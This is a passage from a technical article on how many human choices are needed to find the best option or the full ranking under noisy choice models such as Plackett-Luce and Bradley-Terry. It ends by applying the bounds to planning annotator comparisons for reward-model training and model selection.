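The expected number of choices is therefore at least (K − 1) log(1/(2.4δ))/(R − 1/R)². Since R − 1/R is at most 16ε when ε is below about 0.35, this bound is of order (K/ε²) log(1/δ).

The bound shows how the number of choices grows, but it is a poor estimate of the number itself. For ten designs with ε = 0.125 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives only 30 choices, and replacing R − 1/R with 16ε lowers this to eight.

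The set size also cancels in the method Saha and Gopalan call Halving-Battle, which achieves this rate. It splits the options into groups of k, shows each group a number of times proportional to k/ε², and keeps the options with at least the median number of wins in their group. There are K/k groups, so a round takes on the order of K/ε² choices for any k. Each round halves the number of options and tightens the tolerance by a quarter, so later rounds take fewer choices and the total stays within a constant multiple of the first round's.

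### Ten designs, with and without ties

Two Plackett-Luce populations illustrate what the rate leaves out. In both, the leader beats the runner-up 62.5% of the time. The first has geometric weights of 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on. In the second, the leader has weight 1 and all the others have weight 0.6.

The second population isn't p-separable for any p below 1, because its runners-up are tied. To compare the two populations fairly, suppose the team assumes only that the best option gets at least 1.67 times as many picks as any other option in every set that contains it. The table gives the resulting lower bounds on the expected number of choices at δ = 0.01, using the simplified numerator.

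| Population | Pairs only | Any display set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 designs, geometric weights | 81 | at most 36 |
| 10 designs, nine tied runners-up | 263 | 117 |
| 100 designs, geometric weights | about 420 | at most 36 |
| 100 designs, 99 tied runners-up | 2,890 | 1,100 |

With ten designs, larger sets reduce the bound by slightly more than half in both populations. With a hundred designs, they reduce it by a factor of about 12 for geometric weights but only 2.6 for ties.

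With geometric weights, the leading design gets 40% of the picks from the full set, no matter how many weak designs the team adds. Each pick gives about 0.4 nats of evidence against every very weak design, so the team can rule out ninety of them with the same number of picks it needs to rule out one.

When the runners-up are tied, the leader's share falls from 62.5% in a pair to 15.6% in the set of ten and 1.7% in the set of a hundred. A pick from the set of ten gives 0.032 nats against each runner-up, a quarter of the 0.128 nats from a direct comparison between that runner-up and the leader. But the pick counts against nine runners-up instead of one, so the total evidence per pick rises by a factor of 9/4 = 2.25. If the runners-up have weight w, this factor cannot exceed (1 + w)/w, which is 2.67 for w = 0.6 and close to 2 when the runners-up almost match the leader.

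Larger sets can reduce the number of choices without reducing the amount of reading. With nine tied runners-up, respondents look at 526 designs in 263 pairs, but 1,170 in 117 full sets. With geometric weights, the totals are about 160 for pairs and 180 for a mix of nested sets that reaches the bound of 36 choices. Large sets are therefore most useful when recruiting respondents is expensive and looking at another option takes little effort, as with photographs of handbags. For long written answers, pairs may be more efficient overall.

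### A bound that adapts to the weights

The 2018 worst-case rate treats every population as if it had many near-ties. Saha and Gopalan's 2019 method adapts to the actual weights. Set the top weight to 1, let Δ_i be option i's shortfall from it, and let Θ be the sum of the k largest weights. With display sets of size k, the number of choices needed to find the exact best option is at most of the order of

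(Θ/k) · Σ max(1, 1/Δ_i²) · log(k/δ) · log(1/Δ_i),

summed over the options other than the best.

The factor Θ/k, the average of the k largest weights, measures how much the set size helps. For pairs, it is 0.8 in both populations in the table. For sets of a hundred, it is 0.025 with geometric weights and 0.604 with ties, so the bound's leading factor falls 32-fold in the first population and by only a quarter in the second. In the most favourable case, every option but the leader has almost no weight, so Θ is close to 1 and the saving relative to the worst case is a factor of k.

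In each phase, the method finds a reasonably good option and places it in every group as a common reference. It then drops the options that do clearly worse than the reference and halves the tolerance. Because all the groups share the reference, the method can compare options that never appear together.

Saha and Gopalan also proved a lower bound, which is the larger of two terms:

- log(1/δ) times the sum of w_i/Δ_i², where w_i is option i's weight. A weak option adds almost nothing to this sum.
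- (K/k) log(1/δ), because the study has to show every option.

Even in a very easy population, then, the number of choices falls no faster than in proportion to the set size.

The result is similar when the number of displays is fixed in advance. For this case, the same paper gives a method that splits the displays evenly among groups of k and repeatedly drops the weaker half. It needs at most on the order of (K + k log k)/Δ² displays, up to a slowly growing factor, where Δ is the smallest shortfall. Larger sets don't improve this guarantee, although the paper leaves a gap between the guarantee and the lower bound.

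### Finding the best few

The same pattern holds when the team wants the best r options without ranking them. Chen and colleagues found upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors for every set of Plackett-Luce weights. With display sets of at most k options, the number of choices is of the order of the sum of five terms:

- K/k, to show every option once;
- r, because most of the best r options have to win at least one pick;
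- the total weight of the options outside the best r, divided by w_r, the weight of the weakest option inside;
- the sum of w_r²/(w_r − w_i)² over options outside the best r that have at least half of w_r;
- the sum of w_{r+1}²/(w_i − w_{r+1})² over options inside the best r that have at most twice w_{r+1}.

Only the first term depends on the set size. For a hundred designs and r = 1, displaying all of them instead of pairs reduces the sum from 61 to 12 with geometric weights, but only from about 730 to 680 with ties. These sums leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show only how much the set size matters.

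The omitted factors are large. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2018) point out in *PAC Ranking from Pairwise and Listwise Queries* that Chen and colleagues' method uses on the order of K log¹⁴ K choices with its default settings. For a hundred options, log¹⁴ K is about two billion, so this guarantee is not a suitable basis for planning a study.

Ren and colleagues studied populations in which no weight is more than a constant multiple of any other, so even the worst option has a reasonable chance against the best. With the top weight set to 1 and r between 6 and K/2, they proved that finding r options whose weights are within ε of the r-th largest can require on the order of (K/ε²) log(r/δ) choices, whatever the set size. Larger sets still reduced the number of choices in their simulations, which is consistent with the theorem because it allows savings of a constant factor.

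### Asking for a ranking instead of one pick

Asking people to rank their top m options is a more reliable way to learn more from a large set. In the 2018 paper, Saha and Gopalan showed that this lowers the worst-case rate to (K/(mε²)) log(1/δ), and they gave methods that match that rate up to logarithmic factors.

Under Plackett-Luce, a person ranks a set by picking a favourite, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. The evidence in a ranking is therefore the sum of the evidence in m picks, each subject to the same limit as before. In the 2019 simulations, doubling m roughly halved the number of displays needed.

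The methods use *rank breaking*, which splits each answer into pairwise results. If someone ranks their top three of ten options, the first beats nine others, the second beats eight and the third beats seven, which gives 24 results instead of the nine from a single pick. These results aren't independent, but under Plackett-Luce, the share of results between i and j that i wins still estimates the probability that i beats j, as it does with single picks.

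The factor m describes growth, so the actual saving can be smaller. Suppose each person ranks all ten designs in the example with nine tied runners-up. The leader comes above any given runner-up in 62.5% of rankings, so each ranking provides at least 0.128 nats against all nine rivals at once. The lower bound at δ = 0.01 is then at most 29 rankings, compared with 117 single picks, so ranking could reduce the number of observations by a factor of only about four, not ten. If ranking ten designs takes a person more than four times as long as picking one, the team may gain nothing. The model also assumes that people choose their eighth place as carefully as their first.

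### Other kinds of noise

Rank breaking can work without independence of irrelevant alternatives, a property that holds for Plackett-Luce but not for most choice models. *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* shows that a weaker condition is enough. The paper covers *random utility models*, in which people pick the option whose average utility plus random noise is highest. Gumbel noise gives Plackett-Luce, and normal noise gives the probit model.

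For two options i and j, the *minimum advantage ratio* is the smallest value of f(i|S)/f(j|S) over all display sets of size k that contain both. If the ratio is clearly above 1, people pick i more often than j whatever else is on display, and the team can compare the two by counting their wins. The paper bounds this ratio for several kinds of noise, and Δ is now the difference in average utility.

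| Noise | Minimum advantage ratio |
|---|---|
| Gumbel, scale 1 | exactly e^Δ |
| Exponential, rate 1 | at least e^Δ |
| Gamma, shape 2 and scale 1 | at least 1 + Δ |
| Uniform on an interval of length L | at least 1 + 2Δ/L, for small enough Δ |
| Standard normal | at least 1 + 4Δ/3, for small Δ |

The condition requires the ratio to be at least 1 + 4cΔ/(1 − 2c) for some positive constant c that depends only on the noise. When it holds, a method that repeatedly keeps the winner of each group of k finds an option within ε of the highest average utility using on the order of (K/(c²ε²)) log(k/δ) choices. Larger sets again don't improve the guarantee.

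P-separability is stricter and requires the same ratio to be at least 1/p for every pair of options, in sets of every size. The random-utility condition lets the ratio approach 1 as two options become equally good, so it allows any number of near-ties, and the factor K returns.

The paper also gives a lower bound of order (K/(c²ε²)) log(1/δ), based on hard cases that all have Gumbel noise. This means no method can do better for every model that satisfies the condition, but it remains open whether larger sets could improve the rate under normal noise.

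### Does assuming a model help with pairs?

If a team can only show pairs, assuming that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model lets it use results from one pair to learn about others. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016) showed in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* that this assumption reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor, unless some comparisons are almost certain to go one way.

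Their own method assumes no model. Give each option a score τ_i, the probability that it beats a randomly chosen other option. The method compares each undecided option with random opponents, tracks its share of wins, and settles its position once the confidence intervals separate. To find the top option, it needs at most on the order of

log(K/δ) · F, where F = 1/(τ_1 − τ_2)² + Σ 1/(τ_1 − τ_i)²,

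up to a log log factor. The sum runs over all options other than the best.

The theorem about models covers any family in which i beats j with probability Φ(w_i − w_j), where Φ is a known increasing function and w_i is here the strength of option i on an additive scale. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model both have this form. The theorem requires that

- every comparison probability lies between some floor M and 1 − M;
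- the slope of Φ stays between two positive limits over that range;
- δ is at most 0.15.

Even a method that knows Φ and only has to be right when the model holds then needs at least c · log(1/(2δ)) · F comparisons on average, where the constant c depends on M and Φ. For Bradley-Terry, c is 0.164 when M = 3/8 and 0.07 when M = 1/4.

Heckel and colleagues also showed that the models do not exclude the hardest populations, which is another way they might have helped. For any scores that a population with floor M can produce, some population within the model has the same scores, and so the same F.

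In the example with nine tied runners-up, the leader's score is 0.625 and the others' are 0.486, so F is about 518. At δ = 0.01, the theorem implies that a team needs at least 330 comparisons if it knows choices follow Bradley-Terry but has no minimum for the leader's margin. With such a minimum, the pairs-only bound is 263 without assuming any choice model. The two bounds come from different proofs, so their difference doesn't exactly measure how many comparisons the minimum saves.

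The exception for nearly certain comparisons matters because when each option almost always beats every option below it, the task under Bradley-Terry becomes ordinary sorting. A method that exploits this finds the top option with on the order of K log K comparisons. Heckel and colleagues' method needs on the order of K² log K, because the scores of neighbouring options differ by only about 1/K and comparisons with random opponents rarely reveal the difference.

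They also simulated ten options and compared their method with two designed for narrower classes of populations that include Bradley-Terry. Their method needed fewer comparisons unless the most lopsided contests were close to certain. When they replaced some of the Bradley-Terry probabilities with random numbers, the other methods failed to name the option with the highest score at very high rates, while theirs kept its guarantee. When Bradley-Terry doesn't hold, the option with the highest score may not be the Condorcet winner, so a team that wants the Condorcet winner can't rely on this method without checking that the two are the same.

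For pairwise comparisons with moderate noise, assuming a model saves few observations and can be risky. An assumption about how choices change from set to set helps more with larger display sets, because it lets the team combine picks from different sets.

### Choosing a set size

If the team doesn't know how many close competitors the leader has, showing all ten designs to the first few dozen visitors should give a rough idea, since the leader gets 40% of the picks with geometric weights and 16% with nine tied runners-up. These picks also count towards the study if the stopping rule allows for them. The table applies when the goal is to find the top option.

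| What the team knows about ties | What people report | Which sets to show |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps at every rank, in every display set | Favourite only | Start with all the options and drop the weakest as votes come in |
| A few strong options and many weak ones | Favourite only | Use large sets to remove the weak options, then small sets for the rest |
| Many options close to the leader | Favourite only | Choose the size that is easiest for respondents; large sets save at most two to three times |
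| Many options close to the leader, and a nearly best one will do | Favourite only | Use any convenient size and set a tolerance ε, which saves more than changing the size |
| Many options close to the leader | Top m in order | Use large sets, provided that a ranking costs clearly less than m single picks |
| Nothing | Favourite only | Show the full set to a few dozen people, then follow the row that fits |
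| Anything | Winner of a pair | Use pairs, and assume a model only if it fits and some contests are nearly certain |

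## Learning the full ordering instead of only the top option

A retailer deciding which designs to drop first needs the full ordering, and so does a team ranking ten language-model answers from best to worst. For ten designs with p = 0.6 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound for finding the top option is 35 choices with free display sets and 263 with pairs. For the full ordering, the bound rises fivefold to 175 with free display sets and stays at 263 with pairs.

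### The closest rivals swap two neighbours

For the full ordering, Yang and Feng define J*(f) by the same max-min formula as I*(f), but take the minimum over a larger set, which contains every p-separable f′ whose ordering differs from the true one anywhere. The expected number of choices is at least (log(1/δ) − log 2.4)/J*(f).

Any wrong ordering reverses at least one pair of neighbours in the true ordering, because an ordering that keeps 1 above 2, 2 above 3 and so on is the true one. In the ordinal attraction model, the wrong orderings closest to the true one swap a single neighbouring pair and change nothing else. When both options in that pair are displayed, choosing the better one adds log(1/p) nats of evidence against the wrong ordering, choosing the worse one subtracts the same amount, and any other choice leaves the evidence unchanged. The average evidence per choice is therefore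 log(1/p) times the difference between the two options' choice probabilities, and it is zero if either option is missing from the display set.

For three designs with p = 0.6, the values are as follows.

| Display set | Nats against "2 is above 1" | Nats against "3 is above 2" |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.1043 | 0.0626 |
| {1, 2} | 0.1277 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 0.1277 |
| {1, 3} | 0 | 0 |

Showing all three designs gives less evidence about the bottom two, because most visitors pick the favourite. The best schedule therefore shows {2, 3} to 24.6% of visitors and all three designs to the rest, which gives 0.0786 nats per choice against both rivals. When the goal was to find the top option, the best schedule combined the full set with {1, 2} instead.

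For K options, Yang and Feng found that the best rate in the ordinal attraction model is

J = log(1/p) · (1 − p)/(K − 1 + p).

The optimal display sets are nested in the opposite direction from before. They are the full set, the set without the best option, the set without the best two, and so on down to the bottom pair. The full set of K options gets a share (1 − p^K)/((1 − p)(K − 1 + p)) of the displays, and each smaller set of n options gets a share (1 − p^n)/(K − 1 + p).

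For ten designs with p = 0.6, this means showing all ten to 26% of visitors and each smaller set to between 7% and 10%. With p = 0.9, the full set's share rises to 66%, because noisier choices spread more evenly over the ten designs and even the weakest get enough picks to be told apart. Always showing all ten would take 53% more choices than the best mix at p = 0.9. At p = 0.6, it would take about 15 times as many, because hardly anyone picks the ninth or tenth design when the favourite is also shown.

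### Why larger sets save less than before

With pairs, only a direct comparison between two neighbouring options gives evidence against the rival ordering that swaps them. There are K − 1 such rivals, so the best schedule divides the comparisons equally among the neighbouring pairs. Its rate is d/(K − 1), the same as for finding the top option. In the ordinal attraction model, these comparisons work for finding both the top option and the full ordering, because every option except the top one is compared with a better one.

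The next table gives the lower bounds at δ = 0.01, with the simplified numerator.

| | Pairs only, either goal | Any display set, full ordering | Any display set, top option |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 5, p = 0.6 | 117 | 84 | 34 |
| K = 10, p = 0.6 | 263 | 175 | 35 |
| K = 5, p = 0.9 | 2,690 | 1,735 | 853 |
| K = 10, p = 0.9 | 6,050 | 3,500 | 905 |

Free display sets reduce the bound for the full ordering by a factor of (1 + p)(K − 1)/(K − 1 + p), which is less than 1 + p and so less than two. The saving for the top option grows in proportion to K.

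A pick of the favourite from the full set is evidence against every other option being first, but it provides much less information about how the others rank. If we add up the evidence from one pick against all K − 1 swaps of neighbouring options, the intermediate probabilities cancel, leaving log(1/p) times the difference between the first and last options' probabilities of being picked. That difference is less than 1 − p however large the set is, and in a pair it is (1 − p)/(1 + p).

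The equal bounds for the two goals in the pairs-only column are specific to the ordinal attraction model. In the Plackett-Luce population where each weight is 0.6 times the one before, distant options are easy to tell apart but neighbours are not. With pairs only, the bound for ten options is then about 80 for finding the top option and 263 for finding the full ordering.

### Nested Partition

Yang and Feng turn the nested schedule into a procedure called *Nested Partition*. It shows a set of options and counts votes until a wide gap opens in the sorted vote totals. It then splits the set at the gap and treats each part as a smaller ranking problem.

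```
votes = 0 for every option

partition(active):
    if active has one option: return it
    repeat:
        show active to the next person
        add 1 to the votes of the option picked
        sort active by votes, highest first
        if two neighbours in this list are M or more votes apart:
            high = the options above the gap
            low  = the options below the gap
            return partition(high) followed by partition(low)

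answer = partition(all K options)
```

Nested Partition is structured like Quicksort, a standard algorithm that sorts a list by splitting it into high and low parts and then sorting each part the same way. Quicksort splits the list by comparing every item with one chosen item, the pivot. Nested Partition has no pivot, and it keeps all earlier votes when it moves to a smaller set. Quicksort is also fastest when the two parts are about equal, whereas in the ordinal attraction model the best split usually separates the leader from everyone else.

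The threshold is

M = (log(1/δ) + log(K − 1))/log(1/p),

rounded up. With three designs, p = 0.6 and δ = 10%, M is 6. In the hardest case for finding the top option, design A takes about 29 visitors to get six votes ahead of B. By then B is about 3.6 votes ahead of C, and the remaining 2.4 votes take about ten more visitors with only B and C on display. The retailer gets the full ordering from about 39 visitors, compared with about 31 for the top option alone under Nested Elimination.

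The proof reuses the gamblers from Nested Elimination, with one for each pair of neighbours in the true ordering. If A ranks just above B, the gambler for that pair bets on B against A. The procedure puts B in a higher part than A only if B leads A by at least M votes, which happens with probability at most p^M. If the final ordering is wrong, the procedure must have separated at least one pair of neighbours in the wrong order. There are K − 1 such pairs, so the total error probability is at most (K − 1)·p^M in every p-separable population.

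This allowance covers K − 1 possible mistakes, while Nested Elimination allows for 2^(K−1) − 1. For ten designs with p = 0.6 and δ = 0.01, M is 14 with this allowance and 22 with Nested Elimination. A team that only wants the top option can therefore show all ten designs until one leads every other by 14 votes. The same kind of argument, with gamblers who bet on each rival against the best design, guarantees the answer. In the hardest population this takes about 87 visitors, fewer than Nested Elimination's 104. It is a poor choice for noisier populations, because at p = 0.9 it takes about 4,200 visitors, while Nested Elimination takes 2,630.

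### How Nested Partition compares

The obvious alternative is to find the best option with Nested Elimination, remove it, and repeat with the rest, allowing each round an error probability of δ/(K − 1). Yang and Feng call this *Repeated Nested Elimination*. For the ordinal attraction model at δ = 0.01, the formulas for the two procedures give these approximate averages, which leave out corrections that stay bounded as δ shrinks.

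| | M for Nested Partition | Nested Partition | Repeated Nested Elimination | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 5, p = 0.6 | 12 | 138 | 267 | 84 |
| K = 10, p = 0.6 | 14 | 336 | 850 | 175 |
| K = 5, p = 0.9 | 57 | 2,790 | 6,340 | 1,735 |
| K = 10, p = 0.9 | 65 | 6,440 | 21,000 | 3,500 |

Repeated Nested Elimination wastes choices because each round shows small sets of leaders to determine first place, then discards the information collected about the other options. Even as δ shrinks, it still takes about 1.7 times as many choices for ten designs at p = 0.6 and 2.2 times as many at p = 0.9.

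Nested Partition also needed far fewer choices in Yang and Feng's simulations, especially with many options. A simpler version that only ever splits off the current leader often did about as well, but it was noticeably worse in some cases with p = 0.9. Nested Partition also did well on the populations fitted to the film and logo rankings.

In the ordinal attraction model, Nested Partition's number of choices exceeds log(1/δ)/J by at most a constant, so it is optimal there as δ shrinks. In other p-separable populations the guarantee is weaker. Yang and Feng prove that its rate is at least φJ, where

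φ = (K − 1 + p)/((1 + p)(K − 1)),

which is below 1 for more than two options. The number of choices is therefore at most log(1/δ)/(φJ), plus a constant. Their main text multiplies by φ instead of dividing by it, which would put the procedure below its own lower bound. The proof in their appendix supports the version given here.

With ten designs and p = 0.6, φ is 2/3, so the guarantee allows 50% more choices than in the ordinal attraction model. The product φJ equals d/(K − 1), the rate that pairs alone can guarantee. For an unknown population, the guarantee is therefore no better than that of careful pairwise comparison, although the procedure does better in every case that Yang and Feng simulated. They conjecture that the factor φ is only an artifact of the proof.

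Yang and Feng state the lower bound for any population, but their proof establishes log(1/δ)/J only for the ordinal attraction model. Populations with clearer preferences can need far fewer choices. The ordinal attraction model is the hardest case for finding the top option, but nobody has shown that it is also the hardest for learning the full ordering, so the true worst-case rate lies between d/(K − 1) and J.

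### Many options and the extra logarithm

These bounds, like those for the top option, compare the true ordering with one rival at a time. But a full ordering has K − 1 rivals that are almost equally close, and the study has to rule out all of them. If each of nine neighbouring pairs has a 1% chance of coming out in the wrong order, the chance of at least one mistake is nearly 9%. To keep the total error probability at δ, the study has to keep each pair's error probability to about δ/(K − 1), which takes about log(K/δ)/d comparisons per pair instead of log(1/δ)/d.

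Finding the top option avoids this extra logarithm, but the full ordering does not: with pairs, the number of comparisons grows like K log K even at a fixed δ. Zhu and colleagues showed that, when every comparison has error rate e, the best expected number is within a constant factor of

K log K/(1 − H(e)) + K log(K/δ)/d,

where H(e) is again the entropy in bits. The first term is the cost of finding the ordering and the second is the cost of making sure of it.

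Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found the exact constant when K grows and the error probability slowly goes to zero. The number of comparisons is

K log₂K · [1/(1 − H(e)) + 1/((1 − 2e) log₂((1 − e)/e))],

up to a factor that approaches 1. With e = 0.375 the bracket is 21.9 + 5.4 = 27.4, so sorting a long list takes about 27 times as many comparisons as it would without noise. The formula assumes that asking the same question again gives a fresh, independent answer.

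The comparisons that find the ordering might also confirm it, so the number needed for both tasks isn't obviously the sum of the numbers needed for each. Gu and Xu's proof separates the two tasks by dividing the true ordering into small groups of consecutive options. Comparisons between groups provide most of the information needed to find the ordering, but only comparisons within a group can confirm which of two neighbours in it is better.

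Their method also resembles Quicksort:

1. Sort a random sample of about K/log K options, which serve as pivots.
2. Use a noisy version of binary search to place every other option between two pivots, accepting a small chance of error.
3. Sort each of the resulting short lists with a very low error probability.
4. Find the few options that landed in the wrong list and move them.

Inserting options one at a time into a sorted list is simpler, but Gu and Xu proved that it can't reach the best constant. Each new option needs a reliable check against both of its neighbours, which doubles the second term. At e = 0.375 this adds 20% to the total.

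Even with ten designs, the number of choices needed to find the ordering matters. Identifying one of 3,628,800 orderings takes 21.8 bits of information, and a comparison with e = 0.375 provides at most 0.0456 bits. A pairs-only study that is right 99% of the time must therefore average at least 470 comparisons for some orderings, well above the small-δ bound of 263. A pick from all ten designs can provide up to 0.95 bits, about 21 times as much as a comparison. At ordinary values of δ, larger sets can reduce the number of choices by more than a factor of 1 + p, because that limit applies only to the part that grows with log(1/δ). Nested Partition averages about 336 choices, which is already fewer than any pairs-only method could achieve in this population.

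Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, found the same pattern in growth rates. If people almost never make mistakes, showing m options at a time reduces the number of choices by a factor of order log m. Under Plackett-Luce with ordinary noise, larger sets don't improve the worst-case growth rate.

They also dealt with pairwise comparisons whose gaps are unequal and unknown. Their method inserts options one at a time, starting with an optimistic guess about how clear the comparisons are. If the guess is too optimistic, the attempt will usually end with "unsure" instead of a wrong position, and the method tries again with a smaller guess. The total is at most of the order of

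Σ (1/Δ_i²) · (log(K/δ) + log log(1/Δ_i)),

where Δ_i is the smallest gap between option i and any other. When gaps never shrink with distance in the ordering, no method that works without knowing them can do better by more than a constant factor, provided that δ is small enough or the gaps don't differ too much. One near-tie at the bottom of the list can therefore dominate the cost of the whole study, and a team that doesn't care about it should settle for a partial ordering.

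### Ranking by counting wins

Some teams can't use earlier answers to choose later comparisons, because they have to request every comparison in one batch or because the data already exist. The simplest method is then to compare random pairs and rank the options by how many comparisons each one wins.

Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, analysed this method without assuming any choice model. An option's score is again its chance of beating a randomly chosen option, but Δ is now the smallest difference between neighbouring scores. Their theorem implies that about 32 K log K/Δ² comparisons are enough to recover the whole ordering by score, with an error probability of at most K^(−13). When the pairs are chosen at random, no method can reduce the number of comparisons needed by more than a constant factor across all populations with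 the same Δ.

The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on whether distant options are easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones. If every comparison has the same error rate e, neighbouring scores differ by only (1 − 2e)/K, and the number of comparisons needed to order the options by score grows like K³ log K. Two neighbours are then equally likely to beat any given third option, so only their direct comparisons separate them, and their other results add noise. Zhu and colleagues showed that on the order of K² log K comparisons are enough for a non-adaptive study of such a population, which can take a majority vote in each pair.

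The next table shows roughly how many comparisons ten designs need for 99% confidence when every pair appears equally often. The estimates use a normal approximation because the theorem's constants are far too conservative for such a small study.

| Population | Counting wins | Majority vote in each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Every comparison has error rate 0.375 | 32,000 | 8,300 |
| Plackett-Luce, each weight 0.6 times the one before | 2,250 | 6,300 |

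In the second population, a better design also does better against third options, so comparisons with third options help to rank it. Counting then needs only about a third as many comparisons as the majority votes. An adaptive study that can show larger sets still needs far fewer choices, since Nested Partition takes roughly 340 in that population too.

Shah and Wainwright also compared counting with *Spectral MLE*, a method that fits a Bradley-Terry model, for the easier task of finding the top quarter of 500 options. Counting succeeded in every simulated population that satisfied their condition on the scores. Spectral MLE succeeded when the choices followed Bradley-Terry or Thurstone's model but often failed otherwise, and it took about 100,000 times as much computing time. Counting was also more accurate on three sets of answers from paid online workers, who compared distances between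 cities, piano notes, and numbers of spelling mistakes.

Counting wins is enough when comparisons are easy to collect, the scores are far apart, and the team wants the ordering by score. That ordering matches the head-to-head ordering if a better option does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. Otherwise the two orderings can differ, however many comparisons the team collects.

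## Planning human comparison data for AI training

AI developers collect many of their human comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores a language model's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual steps. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the model until preferred answers tend to score higher. They then train the language model that writes the answers to produce ones that score well, with a penalty for drifting far from its earlier behaviour.

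The scores follow the Bradley-Terry model on a logarithmic scale. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ is

1/(1 + e^(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

In the simplest version, the language model turns each prompt-answer pair into a list of numbers, called features, and the score is a weighted sum of them. Fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

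Training a reward model differs from the handbag study in three ways. The retailer asks about the same ten designs repeatedly, while a reward model's training data covers thousands of prompts with few labels for each. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a label on one prompt also changes the scores on others. Developers want to predict which of two new answers people would prefer, so they don't need to certify the best answer to any prompt in the data.

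The identification bounds still apply directly when a team is choosing from a fixed set of candidates, such as versions of a model or answers for one user.

### From agreement between annotators to p

To use the bounds, a team needs p, but what it usually has is the rate at which two annotators agree. Suppose every annotator picks the better answer with probability a, independently and for every pair. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

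agreement = a² + (1 − a)², which gives a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))/2.

Annotators comparing outputs for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 language model, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The formula gives an accuracy a of 0.84, so the error rate e is 0.16 and p is 0.19. One comparison then provides 1.12 nats of information, nearly nine times as much as at p = 0.6.

Suppose a team wants to name the best of four answers to one prompt with 99% confidence. If annotators only compare pairs, the lower bound is 3 × 3.73/1.12, or about 10 labels, and the exact numerator raises it to 12. If they can pick from all four answers and p stays the same, the bound is 3.4 picks, or 4.1 with the exact numerator. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of agreement, using the simplified numerator. It also gives the average length of a study that uses an existing method, a chain of three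 Wald tests.

| Agreement | Accuracy a | p | Pairs, lower bound | Pairs, chain of Wald tests | Any display set, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 0.38 | 26 | 40 | 9.3 |
| 65% | 77% | 0.29 | 17 | 27 | 5.8 |
| 73% | 84% | 0.19 | 10 | 18 | 3.4 |
| 80% | 89% | 0.13 | 7 | 12 | 2.4 |

At 73% agreement, Nested Elimination needs a lead of four and takes about six picks on average.

These numbers are optimistic, mainly because real pairs aren't equally hard. Suppose annotators are 95% accurate on half of the pairs and 67% accurate on the other half. They still agree with each other 73% of the time overall, but p on the hard pairs is 0.50. If all four answers to a prompt are that close, the pairs-only bound rises from 10 labels to 49. A team should therefore measure agreement on the kind of pairs it has to decide, which are often the close ones.

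The plan should also allow for measurement error. If two annotators label the same 200 pairs and agree on 73%, the 95% interval for agreement runs from about 67% to 79%, and p could be between 0.13 and 0.27. If p is 0.27, the bound for four answers is about 15 labels.

The figure of 3.4 picks also assumes that p = 0.19 in the full set, meaning that 81% of annotators would pick the same answer out of four. That is a lot of agreement to expect when all four answers come from one model, and the first few dozen picks will show whether it is realistic. The formula also counts every disagreement as a mistake, although annotators may want different things.

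### Choosing from a fixed set of candidates

Versions of a model are usually much harder to tell apart than answers to one prompt, because the better version still loses on many prompts. Suppose a team has five versions, and the best one gives the better answer to 57% of prompts against each of the others. Annotators who are right 84% of the time will prefer it in only 55% of comparisons. With pairs only and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 820 comparisons, compared with about 380 if annotators never made mistakes. Both figures assume the team knows the size of the lead. Without a known minimum lead, the bound is about four times as high. The team should also draw a new prompt for each comparison, because if it reuses a small set, it may only learn which version is best on those prompts.

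A team with many candidates and a small budget can try to keep its expected loss small, even though it can't certify a winner. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, study this problem when evaluators can give one item a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or compare two items. They assume that ratings are right 75% of the time and comparisons of two random items 85%. A rating costs one unit, a comparison costs two or three, and the budget is four units per item. At three units per comparison, a team with 40 items can afford 53 comparisons, but naming the single best item with 99% confidence would take at least 130 at p = 0.19.

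The method keeps a running estimate of each item's quality and sets a cutoff that the desired number of items should exceed. It then chooses the evaluation that most reduces the expected loss from putting items on the wrong side of the cutoff, per unit of budget. Near the end of the budget, it switches to a rule that considers only the immediate improvement in the final selection. In the 40-item example, it spends the first half of the budget mostly on ratings, spread almost evenly at first. It gradually shifts to comparisons, concentrating them on items near the cutoff.

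Goldberger and Rudi simulated 24 configurations with 10 to 160 items to test an adaptive method that mixes ratings and comparisons. They measured loss as the shortfall in quality from the best possible selection. Ratings alone gave 1.34 to 15.9 times the loss of the mixed method. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixed method when a comparison cost two units. At three units, the loss grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the mixed method. A simpler plan, which spends half the budget on ratings and then half on comparisons, had a higher loss than the mixed method in 22 configurations, by up to 29%. That difference may be acceptable to a team that doesn't want to run an adaptive algorithm. The case for ratings depends on their cost and accuracy, which the simulations assume, so a team should measure both before relying on ratings.

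### One answer for one user

Choosing an answer for a single user is also an identification problem, but one that allows perhaps ten questions. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) generate 20 written answers or 40 images and ask the user to compare pairs of them. At p = 0.19, the pairs-only bound for 20 candidates is 63 comparisons. A user who never made a mistake would still need 19, because every candidate except the winner has to lose at least once.

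The UserAlign method needs fewer comparisons because it describes every candidate by a shared set of features, 64 for text and 512 for images, and assumes that the user's taste is a set of weights on those features. Each comparison rules out all the weights that would have produced the opposite choice, which also eliminates many candidates that the user never saw. The next comparison is between the current best guess and the candidate that could beat it by the most under any remaining weights.

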